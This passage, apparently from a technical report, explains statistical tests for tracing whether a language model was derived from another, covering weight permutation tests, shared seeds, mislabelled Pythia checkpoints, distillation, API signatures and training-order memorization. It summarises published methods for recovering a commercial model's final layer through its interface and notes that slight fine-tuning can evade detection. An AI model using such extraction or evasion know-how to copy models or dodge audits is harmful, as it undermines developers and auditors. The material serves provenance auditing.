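So MDIR responded to the shared starting weights but not to the shared data. The models with different seeds still showed some block-shaped patterns in their attention matrices, which the researchers interpret as a sign that training on the same data may produce similar attention features.

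The proposed explanation for the seed's lasting effect starts with changes to the weights that leave a model's output the same, such as rotating its internal coordinates. These changes don't affect the prediction error, so the gradient doesn't push the weights in those directions. Training therefore leaves the model's coordinates roughly where the initialization put them, and two models with the same initialization keep the same coordinates. The argument is exact only under idealized conditions. The experiment used small models and short training runs, so it doesn't show how long the match would last over trillions of tokens.

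MDIR's definition of related models explicitly includes pairs with the same seed. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis requires independent initializations, so such pairs violate it too. Their exact tests would probably detect such a pair, since every hidden unit starts with the same values in both models. Rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct in this case, but it would not prove that one model was copied from the other.

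Two developers could use the same seed because both left a default setting unchanged. NVIDIA's documentation for its Megatron training software gives 1234 as the default seed. The original Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, also used 1234.

However, two programs with the same seed produce identical weights only if they also draw the random numbers in the same order and fill matrices of the same shapes. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the machine-learning library PyTorch, results can differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPUs and GPUs even with identical seeds. An accidental match is therefore most plausible when two developers follow the same public recipe with nearly the same software.

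A developer can rule out this explanation in advance by choosing a seed at random and keeping it private. If the seed is a random 32-bit number, another developer has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of choosing the same one.

If both developers used a known default, an auditor could try to regenerate the starting weights and calculate how each model's weights had changed from them. A fine-tune should retain most of what its parent learned, so the two models' total changes should point in nearly the same direction. The changes from two separate training runs should be less similar, although runs on the same data in the same order might be hard to distinguish from copying.

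### The mislabelled PolyPythias models

In October 2026, researchers discovered that some public models with supposedly different initial weights had started from the same ones. *PolyPythias*, the collection of Pythia models trained from several seeds, includes three "weight-seed" models of 160 million parameters, described as using the same data order as Pythia-160M but different initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) wanted to use these models to study the effect of initialization, and first checked the saved checkpoints.

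At step 0, before training, the models looked independent of Pythia-160M. Their random weights differed from its weights by about $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the weight vector, which is the distance between two vectors of equal length at right angles. At step 1, their weights were identical to Pythia-160M's. The learning rate for the first step was zero, so training couldn't have changed the weights, and something else had apparently replaced them with Pythia-160M's.

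To show that the finished models descended from the step 1 weights, the researchers then used the embedding table's padding rows, spare rows for tokens that never occur in the training data. These rows receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay only shortens them, so they keep their initial direction. In all three models, every final padding row had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1.

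The three models weren't exact duplicates of Pythia-160M, apparently because the optimizer, Adam, had kept its running averages from a gradient computed on the discarded weights, which changed the first real update. By the end of training, they were about as far from Pythia-160M as models that shared its initialization but saw the data in a different order.

Anyone who used the weight-seed models to check an independence test for false positives could have mistaken a correct result for a false positive. The error doesn't affect every PolyPythias model. The models in the main collection are meant to differ in both initial weights and data order, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that the three 160-million-parameter models they examined from it did use different initializations.

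The case also shows that one early checkpoint is not enough to settle a dispute. From the step 0 files alone, the models would have seemed independent. Their common origin was visible only in the next checkpoint and the padding rows that connected it to the finished models.

### What a high p-value means

An exact test is equally likely to give independent models any of its possible p-values, so a very high p-value is no stronger evidence of independence than a moderate one. The distance test's p-value of 0.98 for Llama and Llama 2 is hardly better evidence than the 0.25 from matched activations.

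How much a high p-value should reassure a tester depends on the test's power. Suppose that the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a derivative, and uses a threshold of 0.01. The probability of dependence after a p-value above the threshold would be:

| What the tester assumes about derivatives | Power of the test | Probability of dependence after a high p-value |
|---|---|---|
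| None have shuffled units, and the test detects 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Half have shuffled units | 45.5% | 36% |
| All have shuffled units | 1% | 50% |

In the last row, the result doesn't change the tester's initial estimate at all.

A test can have low power even when nobody has tried to hide copying. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with a new vocabulary, MDIR at first failed to detect the retrained Qwen model, although the model had inherited everything except its embedding table. A test can also fail because it compares the wrong weights. A tester who compared only StripedHyena's gate and up projections with Mistral 7B's would have missed the connection.

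A tester who gets a high p-value can learn more by trying a test that doesn't depend on the order of the units and by comparing other parts of the models. The known model's developer can estimate the test's power by fine-tuning, pruning and disguising copies of its own model and counting how many the test detects.

### Distillation

Even a more powerful weight test would not detect ordinary distillation. Unless the developer also reused the teacher's weights, the student counts as independent of its teacher, and a high p-value is the correct result.

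A student can still acquire traits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. Tang and colleagues studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a teacher to favour a particular animal, had it write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of them. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The researchers then measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

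Earlier work had suggested that this kind of transfer might require the teacher and student to share an initialization. In the Pythia experiments it was much stronger when they were the same model, but it didn't disappear when they were independent:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
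| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

The 19% in the last row represents 5,010 students. If the teacher's preference had no effect, a count above 586 would occur less than 5% of the time. Preferences also passed between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures.

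Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Even so, an auditor can't infer from independent weights that a model is free of another model's biases. In a dispute over distillation, the useful records are the student's training data and the teacher's usage logs, which may show who requested large amounts of its output.

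## Why can the test not be run when the suspect's weights are hidden?

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere doesn't publish those of Composer 2, which it built from Kimi. If Anysphere had denied the connection, Moonshot couldn't have run a weight-based test, because it would have had every parameter of one model and none of the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues call such tests "inapplicable" when the tester has no access to the suspect's weights.

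### Where the tests need the suspect's weights

Every similarity score compares the two models part by part, so the tester needs the same kind of data from both.

| Calculation | What the tester needs from the suspect |
|---|---|
| Distance score in PERMTEST | Every weight, in its original position |
| Matching by weights | The rows of the up projection in every MLP |
| Matching by activations | The value of every hidden unit at every token of the test input |
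| Robust test | The gate and up-projection values of every hidden unit at every token |
| Rank correlation and Fisher's method | Nothing beyond the matchings |

For a model shaped like Llama 3.1-8B, the up projection of a single MLP has 14,336 rows of 4,096 numbers. The customer can't get the activations either. An interface runs the customer's prompt through the whole network, but the hidden units' activations stay on the provider's servers, and the customer receives only the output of the last layer.

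The tester needs the suspect's weights but doesn't need to trust whoever supplied them, because the validity proof assumes nothing about the suspect's training. For example, Miqu's low p-value is good evidence that the leaked file depends on Llama 2, regardless of who leaked it.

A p-value is evidence only about the file the tester examined. A company that wanted to hide copying could hand over an unrelated model, and the test would correctly find no sign of dependence. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the file is the model used in the company's product.

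### Why outputs can't take the place of weights

A tester could instead compute a score from the models' outputs, which interfaces do return. Zhu and colleagues computed one such score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' next-token probabilities. It is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. They reported only the raw divergence because PERMTEST can't turn it into a meaningful p-value.

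To see why, suppose that the suspect is an exact duplicate of the known model, and let the score be minus the divergence. The original pair scores 0. The tester then makes 99 copies of the known model by reordering its hidden units. Reordering doesn't change the model's predictions, so all 99 copies score 0 too. No copy beats the original and all of them tie with it, so the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + 0 + \xi}{100},$$

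where $\xi$ is a random whole number from 0 to 99. If the random number generator returns 0, the p-value is 0.01. If it returns 57, the p-value is 0.58.

If an unrelated model whose divergence from the known model is 0.3 takes the duplicate's place, the original and every copy score −0.3, and the p-value is again $(1 + \xi)/100$. The duplicate and the unrelated model therefore each have a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01. With 9,999 copies the p-value could go as low as 0.0001, but it would still be a random number unrelated to the models.

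A different rule for ties wouldn't help. If the tester counted every tie as a copy that scored higher than the original, the p-value would always be 1, and the test would never detect a derivative. If the tester ignored ties, the p-value would always be 0.01, and every model would look like a derivative.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so summing the hidden units in a different order can change the last digits of the output. An exact duplicate run on identical hardware and software might therefore match the original exactly but the reordered copies only almost exactly. The test could use that difference, but even slight fine-tuning would normally obscure it.

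The ties occur because reordering never changes the outputs, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the reordered versions apart. The same property lets the tester create plausible alternative versions without training anything.

### What an exact test on outputs would need

Outputs can still, in principle, refute independence. If two models' weights are independent, their answers to a list of prompts fixed in advance are also independent, because each model's answers depend only on its own weights and any separate randomness in sampling. Proving that the answers are dependent would therefore prove that the weights are dependent too.

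Similar answers don't prove that one model was copied from the other, because two models trained on much of the same web text will often agree anyway. To detect copying from answers, the tester has to know how much agreement to expect without it.

Retraining the known model many times from fresh initializations would provide that comparison and give an exact p-value, because the initialization comes from a known distribution and affects the outputs. But each new version would require another full training run.

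An affordable exact test therefore needs a different random element in the known model's training. The developer has to know its distribution, and it has to leave a trace in the outputs. It must also be cheap to calculate how the suspect would have scored if the random draw had come out differently. There are two main candidates:

- **The order of the training examples.** Developers usually shuffle their data, and a model tends to remember later examples better. The tester can reshuffle the *record* of the order while leaving the suspect's answers as they are. Each reshuffling generally gives a different score, so the copies don't all tie.
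- **A planted random key.** The developer could train the model to repeat a string of 32 random bits, for example. A suspect that was independent of the key would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing it in a single guess. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that the developer has to alter the model to plant the key.

Both tests ask whether the suspect is independent of the order or the key, rather than of the initialization.

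### What output probabilities reveal about the final layer

One part of a model's weights does show in its outputs, if the interface returns enough of the probabilities. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary. The result, $Wh$, contains one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities.

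The vocabulary has many more entries than the vector. In Llama 3.1-8B, $v$ is 128,256 and $d$ is 4,096. All the logits the model can produce therefore lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of a $v$-dimensional space, and $W$ determines that subspace.

A toy model with three tokens and $d = 1$ shows what this can identify. Let $W$ be the column $(1, 2, 4)$, so the logits are $h$, $2h$ and $4h$. Softmax preserves the differences between logits as differences between log-probabilities:

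$$\log p_2 - \log p_1 = h, \qquad \log p_3 - \log p_2 = 2h.$$

The second difference is twice the first for every prompt. Someone who knows $W$ can check a single output for this ratio without knowing the prompt. If fine-tuning changed $W$ to $(1, 2, 4.1)$, the ratio would become 2.1 and the check would fail.

Two groups have shown that this works on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, confirmed that $d$ was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models. They recovered the final layers of both, up to an unknown transformation, for less than $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that $d$ was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, a power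 of two, because errors in collecting the outputs would only raise the estimate.

The subspace also identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. They suggest that an auditor could use this to catch a company that sells access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company uses a system prompt to hide the model's identity.

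A match would be very strong evidence even without a formal p-value. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-8B, 4,096 adjustable numbers would have to reproduce more than 100,000 others by coincidence. A failure to match is weak evidence of independence because, as Finlayson and colleagues warn, a company could avoid detection with slight fine-tuning. The check is therefore useful mainly against companies that serve a model unchanged or adapt it without changing the final layer.

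### Why the recovered layer can't go into the exact test

Outputs never determine $W$ completely. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so a model with the final layer $WG$ and correspondingly altered vectors would give the same outputs. In the toy example, $W$ could equally be $(3, 6, 12)$ with every $h$ a third as large. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover $W$ exactly from the outputs of a standard Transformer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows $G$ to an orthogonal matrix.

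This leftover uncertainty is enough to make the exact test fail. Reordering the embedding dimension multiplies $W$ by a permutation matrix, which is one of the possible matrices $G$. Every reordered copy therefore has the same subspace and would tie on any score computed from it, just as the copies tied on the divergence. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, looks for a near-perfect reordering between the coordinates of two models. It would also fail on a recovered layer, because an unknown rotation would hide the reordering.

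### Signatures that are harder to forge

Anyone who recovers a model's subspace from its interface can make up outputs that fit it, so researchers later looked for signatures that are harder to fake. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that most models normalize the last vector to a fixed length before multiplying it by $W$. The normalized vectors lie on a sphere, which the final layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. In tests on four open-weight models, outputs lay closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its previous checkpoint.

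Known methods of forging this signature require first working out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The researchers estimated that the queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years on their hardware.

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) need only the ranking of the tokens from most to least likely, without the probabilities. A small $d$ rules out most rankings. For example, with seven tokens and $d = 3$, a random $W$ allows only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. They prove that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

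This signature is very fragile. The researchers took 100 rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia-70M and then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

The top part of a ranking can remain possible for a model after changes that make the full ranking impossible. One experiment measured how far down a ranking it was possible to go before the order became impossible for another model. For an unrelated random matrix, this happened before the 100th token. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, it happened only at the 2,481st of 100,352 tokens when tested on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This depth could become a measure of how closely two models are related, but it has no known null distribution. It also depends on model size, and Pythia-160M's larger $d$ raised its score.

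### What the major interfaces return now

Token probabilities have become harder to get from commercial models. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, but many newer models return none.

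| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, according to a user |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | Not available, according to users |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Not available |
| Open-weight models served with vLLM | As many as the host chooses to pass on |

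The entries for GPT-6 are based on OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. The guide tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support. The log-probability option is still listed in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an older interface, with a note that support varies by model.

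Google once promoted the feature, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* includes code for printing each token's log-probability beside those of its alternatives. The evidence that newer Gemini models lack it comes from users on Google's developer forum. One wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. Another, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quoted an error message stating that the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't support it. The entry for Claude comes from documentation that Anthropic published around the time of Claude Opus 4, which lists the log-probability field as ignored.

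Twenty probabilities reveal little about a subspace with thousands of dimensions. A tester is more likely to get full probabilities from a small company that hosts a derivative of an open-weight model. vLLM, a popular program for serving such models, can return any number of scores, but the company decides whether its customers see them.

### Testing weights without publishing them

A p-value reveals almost nothing about the weights used to compute it, so a developer could let someone test a model without publishing its weights. Some ways to do this already exist, and others have only been proposed.

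| Route | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted third party runs the test | Possible now by agreement | A developer with something to hide can refuse |
| A court orders disclosure | Courts have the power now | The accuser needs enough evidence to bring a case |
| A regulator demands access | Some regulators have powers over models now | The powers serve other purposes |
| A law requires developers to deposit a signature | Proposal | Changing the model erases the signature |
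| The developer supplies a cryptographic proof | Working methods for related tasks | High computing cost |

A third party could run the existing tests unchanged and report only the p-value. If the known model is public, only the suspect's developer has to share weights with the third party.

US courts can order the parties in a lawsuit to produce relevant electronic files, and can restrict access to named lawyers and experts. Companies already examine each other's confidential source code under such orders, and model weights are also electronic files. However, the accuser must first persuade a court that the claim is plausible, and may have only the suspect's outputs as evidence.

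The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, through an interface or by other technical means, to check compliance with the Act and investigate systemic risks. A developer who suspects copying can't use this power to inspect a competitor's weights.

Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to share their model's ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's probabilities against the ellipse. This check would help show which model produced an output but would rarely show where the model's weights came from, because fine-tuning changes the ellipse.

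Cryptography could remove the need for a trusted party. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. HuRef already uses one for its fingerprints. Another system, zkLLM, can prove that a particular model produced a particular output, but Finlayson and colleagues note that running the model this way takes much more computation. A similar proof for the matching test would also take a lot of computation, because the similarity table for one layer of 14,336 units has about 206 million entries, each calculated from thousands of numbers.

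However the examiner obtains the weights, the examiner has to check that they belong to the model customers use. The examiner can run the submitted model on new prompts and compare its answers with those from the public interface. If the interface provides token rankings, a ranking that the submitted model's final layer cannot produce would show that the submitted model is not the one customers use.

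These checks can't show whether the developer reordered the hidden units before handing over the file, so the examiner should run the robust test as well as the exact ones. If the developer published a hash of the weights when it launched the product, the examiner can also confirm that nobody has changed the file since.

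## Can an exact test be built from a model's answers or its text?

Kuditipudi and colleagues base their test on the order of the known model's training examples, which slightly affects the probability the trained model assigns to each one. Derivatives of the model inherit this effect with its weights. A tester who has the training transcript, the record of the order, can look for the effect in a suspect model's token probabilities, in its answers, or in text found online.

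### Later examples leave a stronger trace

Training on a passage makes a model assign it a higher probability, and the increase fades as the model trains on other text. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment by Jing Huang, who, like Potts, is one of the test's authors. Huang continued training OLMo-2 7B and inserted a passage once. The model's loss on the passage (the negative log-probability per token) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. Without the insertion, it stayed near 2.74.

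If the effect fades, a model should have a lower loss on examples it saw recently than on similar ones it saw long ago. Potts describes a checkpoint from step 80,000 of a training run. Its loss was lowest on examples from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, and highest on examples from step 100,000, which it hadn't seen yet. A control model trained on a different sequence of batches didn't show this ordering. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the effect palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

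By contrast, the 2023 paper that introduced the Pythia models reported that memorized sequences were no more common from late in training than from early on. Potts thinks the paper probably missed the effect because it counted only sequences reproduced word for word. Stella Biderman, who led that paper, now accepts that order matters. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues state that data from later in training has a larger influence on a model's behaviour. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found a related trace of training order inside a network. After fine-tuning in six stages, the network's average activations for the six stages' data lay along a straight line, in the order of training.

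### Shuffling the record instead of the model

The transcript is a list of passages $x^i$ with the times $t_i$ at which the known model saw them, written $\alpha = \{(x^i, t_i)\}$. The suspect, or a text it may have written, is $\beta$. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \alpha \perp \beta.$$

The test assumes that the developer shuffled the data, so that every assignment of times to passages was equally likely. The tester can then create exchangeable copies of the transcript by shuffling the times while keeping the passages and the suspect fixed. The tester scores the suspect against the real order and against each shuffled order. The rank of the real order's score among the shuffled orders' scores gives an exact p-value, as in PERMTEST.

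Suppose a transcript lists five passages in training order, and a suspect's probabilities for them rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 5 is the most likely. The rank correlation with training order is 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.067.

The score that Kuditipudi and colleagues use is Spearman's rank correlation between the suspect's log-probabilities and the training times:

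$$\phi_{\text{query}} = \rho\big(\{\log \mu_\beta(x^i)\},\, \{t_i\}\big),$$

where $\mu_\beta(x)$ is the probability that the suspect assigns to passage $x$. They convert the correlation to a p-value with the t-distribution, which is a very good approximation for samples this large. The tester therefore queries the suspect once per passage and never has to carry out the shuffles.

This is an advantage over an earlier test that also relied on order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model has trained on a published benchmark by comparing the probability the model gives the whole benchmark in its original order with the probabilities it gives shuffled versions. The basic version needs new probabilities from the model for every shuffle, so very small p-values require a lot of computation, as they do with PERMTEST.

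The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a small correlation $\rho$ and $n$ passages, the t-statistic is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives $t \approx 10$ and a p-value around $10^{-23}$. A correlation of 0.001 gives only $t \approx 1$, which is not statistically significant, and would need 100 million passages to reach $t \approx 10$.

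The proof holds whatever the passages are, and even if the suspect trained on them too, as long as the developer shuffled their order. If a developer trained on web pages first and code last, any independent model that was good at code would seem to have memorized the later examples better. Many developers now train in several phases with different data. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the test still works if the tester uses the order within a single phase that the developer shuffled.

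The procedure dates a sequence that occurs more than once in training by its last occurrence, which could slightly weaken the guarantee. Text with many duplicates would tend to get late dates, and most models assign such text a high probability, so an independent suspect could show a small positive correlation. The reported results on independent models show no sign of this, and a tester could avoid the problem by dating each sequence by a randomly chosen occurrence.

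### Allowing for how predictable the text is

Most of the variation in a passage's probability has nothing to do with training order. A standard licence notice is easy to predict and a page of poetry is hard. Kuditipudi and colleagues remove much of this variation with a reference model $\mu_0$ that is independent of the transcript. They replace the suspect's log-probability with the difference between the two models:

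$$\phi_{\text{query}}^{\text{ref}} = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{\mu_\beta(x^i)}{\mu_0(x^i)}\right\},\, \{t_i\}\right).$$

The choice of reference matters a great deal. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile, a large public text collection, and another on a deduplicated version of it in a separately shuffled order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model against its own training order, using 20 million tokens:

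| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B (original Pile) | $8.0 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Pythia-1.4B (original Pile) | $8.1 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Pythia-160M (original Pile) | 0.0012 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0079 |
| Average of 11 Pythia models | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The best reference was a model of the same size, trained on nearly the same text in a different order. Few developers will have such a counterpart to their own model. The average of 11 models did worse than the best single one, perhaps because several of the 11 had also trained in the deduplicated order, so subtracting their log-probabilities would remove part of the signal.

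The choice of passages matters less. For a fixed number of tokens, using many short sequences rather than fewer long ones made no significant difference. The signal was strongest in sequences from the beginning of a training example and in those the model had trained on recently.

### Results on 41 derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for each Pythia derivative and one to five million for each OLMo derivative. The derivatives included models fine-tuned on example answers, models trained on human preferences, and averages of several fine-tunes. These are six of the results:

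| Derivative | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12B trained on human preferences | $2.6 \times 10^{-161}$ |
| Pythia-6.9B fine-tuned on Tulu instruction data | $4.8 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | $1.3 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| OLMo-7B-0724-Instruct | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Pythia-1.4B fine-tuned on Tulu instruction data | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1.4B fine-tuned for finance | 0.64 |

The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for 34 of the 41 derivatives. (The paper's abstract gives six exceptions, but its tables contain seven.) Some Pythia derivatives reached that level only when the researchers tested the two passes through the training data separately, which makes three tests per model. Multiplying the p-value by three corrects for the multiple tests and changes little.

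Four of the seven exceptions still had p-values below $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The other three, at 0.027, 0.33 and 0.64, were all fine-tunes of Pythia-1.4B, one of the smallest models tested. Their loss on pretraining text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, which is roughly like going from choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 90 to 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection but became much worse in the process. That may be too harsh on a finance model, whose users probably don't care how well it predicts the rest of the Pile.

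Model size seems to matter more than the amount of ordinary further training. The researchers tested the deduplicated Pythia-6.9B at step 140,000 against the order of its first 70,000 steps and got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-66}$. Smaller Pythia models gave a weaker signal. OLMo-7B still correlated with the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. For a later OLMo, trained for 2.3 trillion more tokens after its first pass, the researchers needed 256 million query tokens to get a p-value below $10^{-4}$.

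The test gave the expected results for independent models. OLMo, Llama 3 and a Pythia-6.9B retrained with a different seed all had p-values above 0.1 against both Pythia orders. The 13 derivatives of models trained on the original Pile were a harder check, because they had trained on almost the same text as the deduplicated models. Testing them against the order of the deduplicated Pile and of each pass through it gave 39 p-values, the lowest of which was 0.014, so the test didn't falsely link them to the deduplicated models.

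One base model, published as pythia-2.8b-deduped, had a p-value of 0.91 against the deduplicated order and $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$ against the original one, which strongly suggests that EleutherAI mislabelled it. Someone may have trained the model on the wrong dataset or uploaded a copy of the ordinary Pythia-2.8B under the wrong name. This test can't distinguish the two explanations, but a weight-based test could, because both models' weights are public.

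### Two different null hypotheses

Pythia also shows that the order-based and weight-based tests answer different questions. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia from its own initialization, but gave all the models in a set the same data in the same order. The sizes are therefore independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Each of them nevertheless correlates with the shared order of the original Pile:

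| Model | p-value against the shared order |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| Pythia-2.8B | $5.1 \times 10^{-62}$ |
| Pythia-6.9B | $4.2 \times 10^{-142}$ |
| Pythia-12B | $1.3 \times 10^{-184}$ |

If the developer of Pythia-12B treated Pythia-6.9B as a suspect, the order-based test would reject independence, although neither model contains any of the other's weights. The rejection is correct for the test's null hypothesis, because Pythia-6.9B depends on the order in the transcript, which Zhu and colleagues treat as fixed.

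| Pair of models | Independent initializations? | Suspect independent of the known model's data order? |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its fine-tune | No | No |
| Two sizes of Pythia from the same set | Yes | No |
| Two models with the same initialization but different data orders | No | Yes |
| Two models with different initializations and data orders | Yes | Yes |
| A teacher and its distilled student | Yes | No, though the trace is very weak |

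A low p-value from the order-based test is therefore evidence of copying only if nobody could have used the same order without copying the model. This is a safe assumption for a private dataset with a private shuffle, since two separate shuffles of a billion examples won't match by chance. It is less safe for Pythia, whose data order is public. Two developers who downloaded the same dataset and used the same software with the same default seed might also get the same order.

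Distillation is the other case where the definitions give different results. A student trains on text from a teacher that was influenced by the order of its own training data, so in principle the student depends on that order too. Potts reports pilot experiments in which the researchers could detect this dependence only with enormous distillation sets, possibly as large as the teacher's training data. The test therefore has little practical use in disputes over distillation.

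### When the suspect returns only text

A tester can estimate a model's token probabilities even if the interface doesn't provide them. The tester sends the beginning of a training passage, asks for one more token, and checks whether it matches the token that came next in the training data. The share of matches over repeated samples estimates that token's probability. With a single sample, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, but the test needs only a rough ranking of the passages.

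Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo-7B with three million passages, each cut off after 16 tokens:

| Samples per passage | Rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | 0.92 | $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |

One sample per passage was enough for a clear result. The p-value was higher with 16 samples than with four, even though the estimates were better, so sampling noise still affects the p-values.

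The suspect in this experiment was OLMo-7B itself, without fine-tuning, and it continued the text it received. A commercial chat model would be harder to test because it may reply to a fragment instead of continuing it, and because the operator's system prompt comes before everything the tester sends.

### What the queries cost

In May 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test through a commercial interface would cost $179.20. They assumed eight million sequences of eight tokens each, because 64 million tokens were typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. Each sequence takes seven requests, because the tester has to send the first token to get the second, the first two to get the third, and so on. These requests use $1 + 2 + \cdots + 7 = 28$ input tokens and seven output tokens per sequence, so the whole test uses 224 million input tokens and 56 million output tokens.

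The estimate used the prices of GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. At the late-2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the same number of tokens would cost:

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (original estimate) | $89.60 | $89.60 | $179.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $22.40 | $28.00 | $50.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $224 | $280 | $504 |
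| GPT-6.1 Sol | $448 | $560 | $1,008 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2,240 | $2,800 | $5,040 |

These are minimum figures. The average prompt is only four tokens long, so a few extra formatting tokens per message would raise the cost noticeably. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would also use more tokens because they always reason before answering. An answer that follows reasoning isn't a plain prediction of the next token.

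The text-only version is cheaper because it requires one token of output per passage. Three million prompts of 16 tokens, with one token returned for each, would cost about $6.30 on GPT-6 Luna. Testing a heavily modified suspect would probably require many more prompts.

Rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than price. The original estimate involves 56 million requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*, customers in the highest usage tier can make 30,000 requests a minute and would finish in about 31 hours. Customers in the lowest paid tier can make 10,000 a day and would need more than 15 years. A provider could also easily notice millions of requests for single tokens and block them.

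### Matching phrases in found text

Kuditipudi and colleagues' first method for text found in the wild relies on models sometimes repeating phrases from their training data, and more often repeating phrases they saw more recently in training. The method has three steps.

1. Index the short runs of tokens (n-grams) in each batch of the known model's training data.
2. Count how many runs of up to eight tokens in the found text match each batch.
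3. Compute the rank correlation between these counts and the order of the batches.

The p-value is also valid for human writing, because under the null hypothesis the text is independent of the order of the batches. A person who quotes Wikipedia will produce matches, but those matches are no more likely to fall in late batches than in early ones.

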